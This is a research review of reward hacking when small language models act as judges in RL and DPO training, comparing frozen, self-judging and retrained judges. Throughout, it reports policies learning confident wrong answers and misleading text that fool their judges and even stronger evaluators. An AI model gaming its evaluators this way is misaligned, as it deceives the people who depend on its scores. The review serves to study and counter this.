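Reasoning judges are more accurate on static tests. Liu and colleagues trained some in two stages, first to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then, with reinforcement learning, to give accurate scores. The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave to policies trained against the 4B and 8B judges didn't collapse. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

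Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had earned these scores with text that misled both the judge and other, stronger judges. The Llama 3.1 8B policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each output with a fixed model's. Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target the misleading text, but the model still didn't detect it.

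These runs scored highest on the study's gold standard, and people discovered that they were failures only by reading the outputs. The one clue in the scores was a sudden rise after hundreds of steps of slow improvement, since writing ability rarely improves that abruptly.

The table compares the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed outputs and the scores that gpt-oss-120b later gave to their policies.

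| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then collapsed |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | hacking, no high scores |
| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | hacking, no high scores |
| 8B reasoning, about 40 tokens of thought | 79.9 | more severe hacking than with 200 tokens |
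| 8B reasoning, about 200 tokens of thought | 86.0 | better, but below the next two on average |
| 4B reasoning, both stages | 85.9 | high |
| 8B reasoning, both stages, about 980 tokens of thought | 89.3 | high |

Agreement did not reliably predict the outcome. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet training against one led to collapse and training against the other led to high scores. The judges that led to high scores had all learned gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning at length. They may have learned its mistakes too, in which case a policy that learned to exploit the judge would also exploit the gold standard. That would explain why poor outputs scored highly.

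This may also help reconcile Liu and colleagues' study with the one by Raychev and colleagues, whose reasoning judges usually produced lower-rated policies than their A-or-B judges did. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, because in a test with a 4B judge it had led to much higher accuracy (83.2%) than imitating the reasoning of Qwen3-32B (64.7%). Liu and colleagues' judges did badly when trained this way.

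Two smaller experiments are closer to what a developer with a zero-shot judge would face. Policies trained against a fine-tuned 1.7B reasoning judge peaked higher than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart, but they still declined afterward. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as released, with reasoning but no fine-tuning, the policies' rewards from it soon rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b barely improved.

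### The same experiment with pairwise judges

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two judges that compare pairs of outputs, both based on Qwen3-8B, one with reasoning and one without. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the policy and rewarded each output by its share of wins within its group. After fine-tuning, the judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs, and the judge with reasoning agreed on 94.8%.

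As before, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking, although that judge was right on nine out of ten fixed pairs. The policy trained with the reasoning judge again got high scores from gpt-oss-120b by misleading it. On Arena-Hard-V2 with style correction, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, nearly matching OpenAI's o3 (92.4% and 86.8%). Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

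The hard prompts cover software engineering, mathematics and similar subjects, and an 8B model cannot match o3 on them. The policy trained with a pointwise judge had reached only 39.1% on these prompts. Comparing outputs therefore did not stop the policy from exploiting its judge. It may even have made the problem worse on this benchmark, because GPT-4.1 also judges by comparing pairs, and the policy had been trained to win such comparisons.

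### Llama 3.1 8B as a yes-or-no judge

Mathematics allows a cleaner experiment because a program can check every answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the school maths problems in GSM8K. The judges were frozen and zero-shot. They were given the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and were asked whether the final answer was right. The reward was based on the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

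The 0.5B policy was trained against one of the judges, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Over 150 steps, the share of its answers to 200 held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 60% to 88%, while its accuracy on those problems went from 33% to 30%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer at the end, about two thirds of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Wang read a sample of these wrong answers from each combination of judge and policy. Most were fluent, confident solutions, usually with a mistaken plan and sometimes with an arithmetic error. In nearly every combination, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't, so checking for long answers would not have caught the problem.

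To measure how far training had degraded a judge, Wang first set a threshold for each combination at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. If $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers above the threshold before training and $f$ is the share later on, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

$h$ is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before training, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The denominator is the share of wrong answers that the judge originally rejected, so $h$ measures only the increase in acceptance during training. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 28% of wrong answers at the start and an average of 76% in steps 101 to 150, so $h = 0.48/0.72 = 0.67$. Wang calls the average over these later steps the plateau.

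In four runs with this judge, the fooled fraction passed one half after 34 to 56 steps. At 64 outputs per step, that is about 2,200 to 3,600 outputs, fewer than many developers would use in a first trial.

### Judges of three families

The table shows Wang's results for the 0.5B policy, which had an accuracy of 33% before training. Wang measured each judge's AUC before training. OLMo 2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

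| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Plateau | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
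| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

Training fooled the larger judge less within each family, but size did not reliably predict the result across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, a much wider spread than the 0.16 gap between the two Llama judges. For a developer who can run only one model of this size, the choice of family may matter more than a few billion extra parameters.

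Qwen2.5 7B did best here and also beat Llama 3.1 8B on the static benchmarks described earlier. But Qwen2.5 is particularly strong at mathematics, so its lead could be smaller on essays or advice.

Judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14, so the relationship could be almost perfect or very weak. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because several combinations share a judge or a policy and so aren't independent. AUC is also a limited guide to the plateau, since Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had practically equal AUCs but plateaus of 0.82 and 0.67.

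Hacking may instead depend on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Wang tested this by comparing the 0.5B policy under the 3B Qwen judge with the 1.5B policy under the 7B one. The 3B judge had the greater advantage over its policy, so its policy should have taken at least as long to hack it, but did so 3.5 times sooner. This favours the judge's own ability as the explanation, although 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

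### When the reward is the correct answer

Accuracy could have stayed flat because of the judges' rewards, or because these small policies couldn't have learned more in 150 steps from any reward. To find out which, Wang repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and tested the resulting policies on 500 held-out problems. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards had kept its accuracy flat. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no gain.

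Llama 3.1 8B was the training judge for only the 0.5B policy. The results are good evidence that a policy can quickly learn to fool this judge, but they don't show that the policy would have learned more from a perfect judge. The weakest judges clearly reduced the policy's accuracy. With OLMo 2 1B as the judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, whereas it stayed at about a third when the policy was rewarded for correct answers.

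Wang also found that checked answers can mislead. During training with Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy of the policy's random samples doubled from 22% to 44%, but the held-out figures above barely moved. Those figures come from greedy decoding, in which the policy always takes its most probable token. In four other combinations with a similar rise, Wang found that the policy's samples had mostly become more like its greedy answers. A developer could get much the same effect without training by lowering the temperature. Comparing checkpoints by greedy decoding as well as by sampling helps distinguish this effect from learning.

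### Early warning signs

To predict before training how badly a judge will fail, Wang screened eight candidate measurements on the first eight combinations and picked the best, the slope that relates a judge's score to the chance that the answer is correct. Wang then fixed the prediction and tested it on three new judges, Llama 3.1 8B and the two OLMo models. The slope put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, while plain AUC got all three right. This is weak evidence, since a random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six.

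Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked the narrower question of which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit first, and had more success. Their judges were given the correct answer but still accepted certain kinds of answer that contain no solution. For each kind, they multiplied how often the untrained policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. This product, which they call exposure, is the rate at which the policy would receive undeserved rewards. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six.

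A judge's weakness matters only if the policy sometimes triggers it. Lyu and colleagues had to plant these flaws in the policy by fine-tuning. The original policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and control runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Wang's policies needed no planting because they gave wrong answers to most or many problems from the start, and the judges already accepted some of those answers.

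Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, and GRPO's arithmetic explains why. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight outputs, each accepted output gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On a hard problem, the exploit may be the only accepted output of the eight, which gives it an advantage of 2.5. On an easy problem with six accepted outputs, its advantage is 0.54. Training therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on prompts that the policy can rarely answer well, so a developer has reason to leave out prompts far beyond the policy's ability.

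### Old-versus-new comparisons

Most of these experiments had judges score one output at a time and trained the policy with GRPO. A developer who labels pairs of old and new outputs for DPO changes both the judging format and the training algorithm, but two further studies suggest that neither change removes the problem.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The policy's accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell while its reward kept increasing. In a preliminary test, they had the judge pick the better of two solutions instead of assessing one. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the policy hacked the pairwise judge faster.

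Their explanation is that the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. A pairwise judge has to pick a winner even when both solutions are right or both are wrong, and it can then choose only for those other reasons. A yes-or-no judge can at least reject two wrong answers. Neighbouring checkpoints often produce outputs that are equally right or equally wrong, so comparing old outputs with new ones is especially prone to this problem.

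Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, and the policy hacked it sooner. The limits are even tighter for a small judge that prints only a letter.

Policies trained with DPO can also learn to exploit the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers, then trained it with DPO to prefer answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from reasoning at length. With reasoning, accuracy was about 80% and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was around 10 points instead of 74. A judge can't wrongly accept more answers than the policy gets wrong, so a policy that is usually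 right has less room for hacking.

The study by Raychev and colleagues is the closest to the developer's setup, since it used online DPO and pairwise verdicts in both orders. Their policies also declined, but less. With A-or-B judges, the final policy was rated on average 60 Elo points below the best snapshot, so the best snapshot would beat it about 59% of the time. With reasoning judges, the drop was 130 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 68%. Both figures overstate the decline, because the best snapshot was the highest of about 47 noisy ratings, and its rating is partly due to luck.

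The milder declines may reflect shorter runs, since these policies wrote 177,000 stories and Liu and colleagues' policies wrote at least seven times as many outputs. DPO's pull towards the reference model is a less convincing explanation, because the gold standard's highest rating rose from 357 to 1122 when Raychev and colleagues weakened that pull by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002. Bigger policies may also peak earlier. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4B policy at around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end.

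The specific numbers carry over less well to paired judging. Wang's fooled fraction has no direct equivalent for pairs, because they have no acceptance threshold, and a plateau of 0.67 on school maths doesn't predict a win rate on essays. None of these studies trained a policy for long on old-versus-new verdicts from an untuned 8B judge.

The source of the old outputs should also matter, though these experiments didn't test it. If they come from the starting model, an exploit that beats ordinary outputs will keep winning throughout training. If they come from a recent checkpoint, the exploit loses its advantage once both outputs contain it, and the win rate drifts back towards 50%. The pressure to use the exploit then fades, but the comparisons don't train the policy to stop using it.

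### Why the training judge's win rate can't measure success

As in the earlier formula for win rates, $p$ is the share of prompts on which the new output really is better. Let $s$ be the probability that the judge picks the new output when it is better, and $m$ the probability that it picks the new output when it is worse. The win rate is

$$w = p\,s + (1-p)\,m$$

Training on the judge's verdicts raises $w$. This can happen because the new outputs get better, which raises $p$, or because the worse ones get more persuasive, which raises $m$. Suppose that early in training $p = 0.6$, $s = 0.7$ and $m = 0.3$, so the judged win rate $w$ is 54%. If the values later become $p = 0.4$, $s = 0.95$ and $m = 0.7$, $w$ rises to 80%, even though the new policy, which was better on most prompts, is now worse on most of them.

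The correction for judging errors described earlier doesn't help if the developer measured those errors before training. In Wang's runs, the share of wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B accepted rose from 28% to 76% because the answers changed, while the judge stayed the same. A test on 200 labelled pairs measures the judge's accuracy on outputs like those in the test, so the developer has to repeat it with outputs of the current policy.

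Held-out prompts don't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues' policies got near-perfect scores from their training judges on prompts that weren't used in training. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was smaller with a judge than with an answer checker. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, an exploit learned on one set of prompts would also work on new ones.

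The developer therefore needs a second judge that takes no part in training. This judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, which is a reason to choose one from another model family. Wang gave Llama 3.2 3B the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge almost never fooled Llama, while those that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges fooled it at rates between 0.07 and 0.36.

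Zhou's results are less reassuring, because after the policy was trained against Qwen3-4B, other judges also accepted its wrong answers more often. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and Gemma 3 12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. Llama had accepted correct answers 27 percentage points more often than wrong ones before the training, but only 8 points more often afterward. Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to all accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones.

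A second judge can therefore signal a problem but can't rule one out. If the policy's win rate rises under the training judge but stays flat under the second judge, the developer should stop and investigate. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that the judges share, as it did with gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

Checks that don't rely on any judge's opinion are safer. One is a set of questions with known answers, like the benchmarks that Oh and colleagues used alongside win rates. A person can also read some outputs from each checkpoint. Reading 50 outputs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 6% of outputs. The pattern that misled gpt-oss-120b appeared consistently in the 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected, so reading a few would have revealed it.

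## Should the judge stay fixed, or change with the policy?

In most of the long runs above, the judge stayed frozen, so the policy could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers can instead have the current policy judge its own outputs, or retrain a separate judge as the policy improves. Retraining has helped when the new labels came from a source other than the judge. When a model supplies its own labels, the judge and policy can drift together while the training metrics still look good.

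### Four designs

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy before training and $\pi_t$ the policy after round $t$. Let $J_0$ be a different model as released, and $J_t$ the same model after retraining.

| Design | Judge in round $t$ | Benefit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen outside judge | $J_0$ | Same standard throughout, and mistakes that may differ from the policy's | Goes stale as the outputs change |
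| Frozen copy of the policy | $\pi_0$ | Same standard, and no second model to run | Goes stale, and shares the policy's blind spots |
| Current policy | $\pi_t$ | May judge better as the policy improves | Moving target, shared blind spots |
| Retrained judge | $J_t$ | Learns from the policy's latest outputs | Drifts if its new labels are poor |

A frozen copy of the policy needs almost no extra memory, because DPO already keeps one as the reference model. But the copy has only the information the policy had learned at the start. If the policy confidently gives a wrong date, the copy will probably accept it, even without any self-preference.

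A judge that changes also makes progress harder to measure. If the win rate rises from 55% in round 2 to 60% in round 3, the rise may be due entirely to the change in judge.

### Self-rewarding training in 2024

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove the limit that a frozen reward model places on training, so they used one model as both policy and judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring an answer out of 5. A model generated the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers as people had. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The researchers used DPO to train it on the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, and the updated model wrote and scored the answers in the next round.

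Over two rounds of DPO, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. It also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. Training on scoring examples selected using human rankings had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, a gain of almost 14 points compared with 3 from self-training.

Answers also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters on average, and these win rates aren't adjusted for length. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later versions when they compared answers blind on 50 prompts, though longer answers may have swayed them too.

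*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added training for judging. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote seven answers per prompt and judged each of them 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, it compared its own judgments in pairs and picked the more accurate ones. DPO then trained the model on both the answers and the judgments. To limit length, the method used the shortest answer with a score near the best as the preferred answer, and the longest with a score near the worst as the rejected one.

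After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure reached 35.5% without judge training, so most of the gain didn't depend on it. There is also little evidence that this training improved the judge. When each final model picked its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with the choice about 64.5% of the time, with or without judge training. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, agreement was 57.4% with judge training and 53.0% without it, a gap that could be due to chance.

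The judge also became more lenient. When the model compared two judgments, it preferred the one that gave the higher score in 63% of comparisons before judge training and in 98% after one round. Training on those preferences raised the judge's average score for a fixed set of the starting model's answers from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5.

The judge's scores rose, but none could exceed 5, so the gap between good and very good answers shrank. Adding the same amount to every score would have preserved the ranking of two answers. The model trained its judging only in the first two of the four rounds because growing position bias prevented further improvement.

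### Keeping the old outputs

Self-rewarding has another problem that a better judge wouldn't solve. As the policy improves, its worst outputs improve too, so the two outputs in a pair become more alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o-mini as an outside scorer, and found that the average score gap between chosen and rejected outputs shrank ninefold over four rounds.

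DPO's gradient is proportional to the difference between $\nabla \log \pi(y_w)$ and $\nabla \log \pi(y_l)$, which nearly cancel when the outputs are nearly the same. Wang and colleagues prove that this difference is at most $C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two outputs. Since $C$ can differ for every pair, the bound doesn't show how quickly the training signal fades as the outputs become more similar. Small judges also often choose almost at random between similar outputs.

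The remedy is a version of the old-versus-new comparison. The current policy and the starting policy each write seven outputs, and the current policy scores all 14. The chosen output is the current policy's best, and the rejected output is the worst of the 14. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" policy, which writes seven more outputs. If one of these beats the chosen output, it becomes the new chosen output. DPO then trains the current policy again on the improved pairs.

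Each round of Wang and colleagues' method needs two training runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4% with their method and 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding. The judge was still the policy itself, so the method doesn't address blind spots. Like other methods that compare old outputs with new ones, it may even strengthen a bias towards a feature that training has changed, such as length.

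### A frozen copy as judge

The simplest form of self-judging labels the data once, before training. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, had a model write four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts. They asked the same model whether each answer was suitable and read the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They then trained the model with one round of DPO on the answers with the highest and lowest probabilities for each prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models on labels from Skywork's 8B reward model and on scores out of 5, as in self-rewarding. The table gives the average over five benchmarks.

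| Labels | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.8 | 7.8 |
| Own scores out of 5 | 48.0 | 5.9 |
| Own probability of "Yes" | 54.4 | 13.2 |
| Skywork 8B reward model | 53.1 | 14.9 |

(Garg and colleagues print 53.5 for the untrained Mistral model, but its five scores average 50.8.)

A model's own labels worked about as well as those of a strong reward model. With 500 questions per benchmark and one run per method, the 1.3-point difference for Mistral is about one standard error. The scores out of 5 did worse, probably because they often tied. On RewardBench, Llama 3 8B Instruct picked the right answer 69% of the time using the probability of "Yes" and 32% using its scores, with ties counted as errors. The experiment had only one round of DPO, though, so the policy had little opportunity to exploit its own judgments.

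Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) ran a longer loop in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. Qwen2.5 7B wrote practice integrals and was trained with GRPO to solve them, while a frozen copy of the model marked its solutions. Its score on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose by 8 points to 43%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, and then levelled off. Formal verification and manual marking confirmed the answers, so the gain wasn't just agreement between judge and policy. But the exam has only 20 problems, so a gain of 8 points is fewer than two problems.

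Simonds and colleagues blame the plateau on the frozen judge. This is plausible, but they didn't test an updated judge. A judge's own ability to solve the problems evidently doesn't cap the policy's. GPT-4o, which scored 42% itself, judged a reasoning model that rose from 50% to 67% and was still improving when the experiment ended. But checking an integral is easier than finding it, and it's less clear that judging an essay is easier than writing one.

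### Fixed and moving self-judges compared

In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) compared the frozen reference model and the current policy as self-judges when training Llama 3 8B Instruct with online DPO. The judge described what was missing from an output, and the output's rating was its similarity to this description, measured by a separate text-embedding model. Stranges and Yang expected the current policy to be the less stable judge, because every update to the policy also changes the feedback it will receive.

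GPT-4o-mini then compared 1,000 outputs of each trained policy with those of the untrained model. The policy trained with the fixed judge won 52.0% of its comparisons, the one trained with the moving judge won 51.3%, and one trained on random ratings won 49.9%. With standard errors of about 1.6 points, none of these differences is significant. Confirming a true gap of 0.7 points would take about 39,000 prompts per policy, so this result is not evidence that the two designs are equally good. The rating method may have given both policies too little signal for the choice of judge to matter, since neither clearly beat the policy trained on random ratings.

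The training loss also fell further with the fixed judge, but it only measures how well the policy fits its judge's labels.

### Has the judge changed, or have the answers?

A frozen judge's scores rise because the answers have become better or more persuasive, but when a policy judges itself, scores may also rise because the judge has become more lenient. A developer can separate these effects by holding either the judge or the answers fixed. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* rescored the starting model's answers with later judges and found that the judges had become more lenient.

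Zhou did the reverse with the self-judged maths policies from the previous section. The judge from before training accepted 65% of the starting policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's, so the wrong answers themselves had become more persuasive. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with an answer key and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge didn't become overoptimistic.

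The effect was weaker when Llama 3.1 8B was both policy and judge. It accepted 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, but had accepted 48% of Qwen3-4B's. So a model isn't always more lenient with its own mistakes than with another model's, though the two sets of wrong answers may have differed in how obvious they were.

A policy's judgments of its own work can also become more accurate during training if its reward comes mainly from another source. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent learned household and shopping tasks mainly from whether it succeeded, with a small extra reward based on its own judgment of which steps had gone wrong. According to GPT-5.5, the accuracy of these judgments rose from 72.6% to 90.1% in 50 training steps. A policy that writes essays has no such success signal to keep its judgments accurate.

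### Retraining the judge each round

If the judge learns from its own verdicts, it mainly becomes surer of them. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, avoid this by building pairs in which the way the outputs were produced suggests which is better. Two copies of a model start from the same weights. The challenger learns to write difficult tasks, and the solver learns to answer them. The judge is an 8B reward model from Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and each round it trains on equal numbers of two kinds of pairs:

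- The solver's answer beats the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solved subtasks beats the solver's answer in one go.

Claude Opus 4.8 checked these labels. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, but 70–80% in later rounds, when the solver could handle the subtasks. If Claude's verdicts were correct, only about 55% of the labels the judge trained on in the first round were right.

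The judge still improved over ten rounds, with its average on RM-Bench rising from 92.61 to 93.95. Almost all of the gain came on hard comparisons, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while accuracy on easy ones fell slightly. An elaborate style therefore misled the judge less often, so the policy has less to exploit.

The effect on the policy was larger. The table compares Qwen3-4B policies trained with frozen and retrained judges. Before training, the policy scored 44.9 on tasks with checkable answers and 9.6 on open-ended tasks.

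| Judge | Checkable, frozen | Checkable, retrained | Open-ended, frozen | Open-ended, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 52.7 | 54.4 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| Skywork 3B | 52.1 | 52.6 | 19.6 | 22.3 |

With the 8B judge, the policy trained with a frozen judge and the one trained with a retrained judge improved at a similar rate for three rounds. The first then levelled off, while the second kept improving through round ten. The two runs differed only in whether the judge was retrained, so this is the clearest evidence that a stale judge can cause a plateau. Retraining helped more on open-ended tasks, where developers most need a judge.

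The gains may not carry over to every policy. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct improved by only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. The judge in these experiments is also a reward model that had been trained on many preferences. Chu and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt a judge that writes its verdicts, so their method is untested on a prompted Llama 3.1 8B.

### Refreshing the judge with expert reviews

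A developer can also bring in new information from an expert who doesn't have time to label every output. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with another Qwen3-8B as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, writing a detailed review and giving a score out of 100. They trained the policy against the judge until the expert's scores stopped rising or for a fixed number of steps. The expert then reviewed new stories, and they used these reviews to update the judge.

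They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{R - R_0}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_0}$$

$R$ is the expert's average score for the trained policy, $R_0$ its score for the untrained one, and $R_{\text{expert}}$ its score for a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. Direct training raised the score by 39 points, so recovering 35% of the gap means a gain of about 14 points. The review counts below are approximate, and most follow from the savings Ye and Benton report.

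| How the judge changed | Expert reviews | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| New grading rubrics in its prompt | 3,000 | up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning on few reviews | 7,500 | about 80% |
| Fine-tuning on many reviews | 50,000 | 100% |
| No judge, expert scores everything | 150,000 | 100% by definition |

Changing the prompt required the fewest reviews, about 50 times fewer than direct training, but nearly all of its benefit came from the first updates. Later rubrics didn't raise the expert's scores further, and the judge soon gave almost every story close to full marks. Fine-tuning changed the judge more thoroughly, but even the smaller number of reviews it used, 7,500, would take a person 625 hours at five minutes each.

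The written reviews were essential. A judge that learned only the expert's scores, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuning budget allowed, failed within 200 steps after every update. A judge that learned from the reviews without the scores did as well as one that had both. Timing matters too, because Ye and Benton found it hard to undo the damage once a policy had learned to exploit its judge.

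In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote research plans and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. The unchanged judge recovered 39% of the gap, and new rubrics did no better. Fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the reviews. Both experiments used only one or two runs per method.

### Which results have an outside check?

An outside check can enter training itself, or it can serve only to evaluate the finished policy. The table separates the two.

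| Study | Who or what labelled the training pairs or outputs | Outside check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Current policy | Human rankings, people, GPT-4 |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Current policy | GPT-4 |
| Garg and colleagues | Policy before training | Mostly known answers |
| Simonds and colleagues | Frozen copy of the policy | Formal verification |
| Stranges and Yang | Frozen copy or current policy | GPT-4o-mini |
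| Zhou | The policy's own model | Answer key |
| Chu and colleagues | Retrained reward model | Known answers, other judges |
| Ye and Benton | Judge refreshed by an expert | The same expert |

All of these studies have some outside check, but in the self-judging ones it is not part of the training loop. A developer who copied only the loop would see acceptance rates, average scores and training loss, all of which measure agreement between the judge and the policy. Zhou's policy would have looked successful on those figures alone.

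Ye and Benton used their expert inside the loop, which is why their judge could recover. But the expert, Claude, also defined success, so a policy that exploited its weaknesses would have counted as an improvement. Training directly on Claude's scores eventually made the stories repetitive, and they had to choose by hand when to stop.

*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), which trained driving and robot policies rather than language models, found that the source of a critic's new labels mattered. A sealed judge, kept out of training, tested each updated driving policy in a city new to that policy. After one round, a critic retrained on its own labels differed from the sealed judge by 0.095, and one retrained on true labels differed by 0.045. The sealed judge rejected all 15 updated driving policies. The self-labelling critic accepted one in every run, and each of those drove worse than the policy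 it replaced.

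## What makes a small judge more reliable, and what does it cost?

Retraining keeps a judge up to date, but a judge can also give better labels without it. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can score 57% or 79%, depending on how the developer asks for the verdict and reads it. Other remedies need more computation, new training data or a second model. Most of the evidence for them comes from fixed test pairs, and few studies trained a policy with the improved judge.

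### Reading the probabilities behind a verdict

A judge that scores an output from 1 to 9 gives each of the nine numbers a probability. Software that reads the judge's text normally gets only the most probable number, the mode. Suppose a judge scores two outputs like this:

| Output | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.35 |
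| Y | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 | 7 | 6.45 |

The judge gives both outputs a 7 in the text, so they tie. The means differ by 0.9 because the judge's second choice was an 8 for X and a 6 for Y.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the mean of a judge's score distribution with using its mode. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored outputs separately and gave no explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% on RewardBench, and from 71.9% to 81.5% on MT-Bench pairs with unanimous human labels. The mode tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was right on 69% of those. Because a tie counted as half right, this added 6.7 points (0.35 × 0.19), nearly all of the 7.1-point gain.

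Using the mean requires no extra judge calls, only access to the probabilities, which a developer running the judge locally already has. But it can't correct a judge that firmly prefers the wrong output. Accuracy rose by 17 points on RewardBench's Reasoning pairs and by less than 1 point on Chat Hard, where many of the wrong answers are deliberately misleading.

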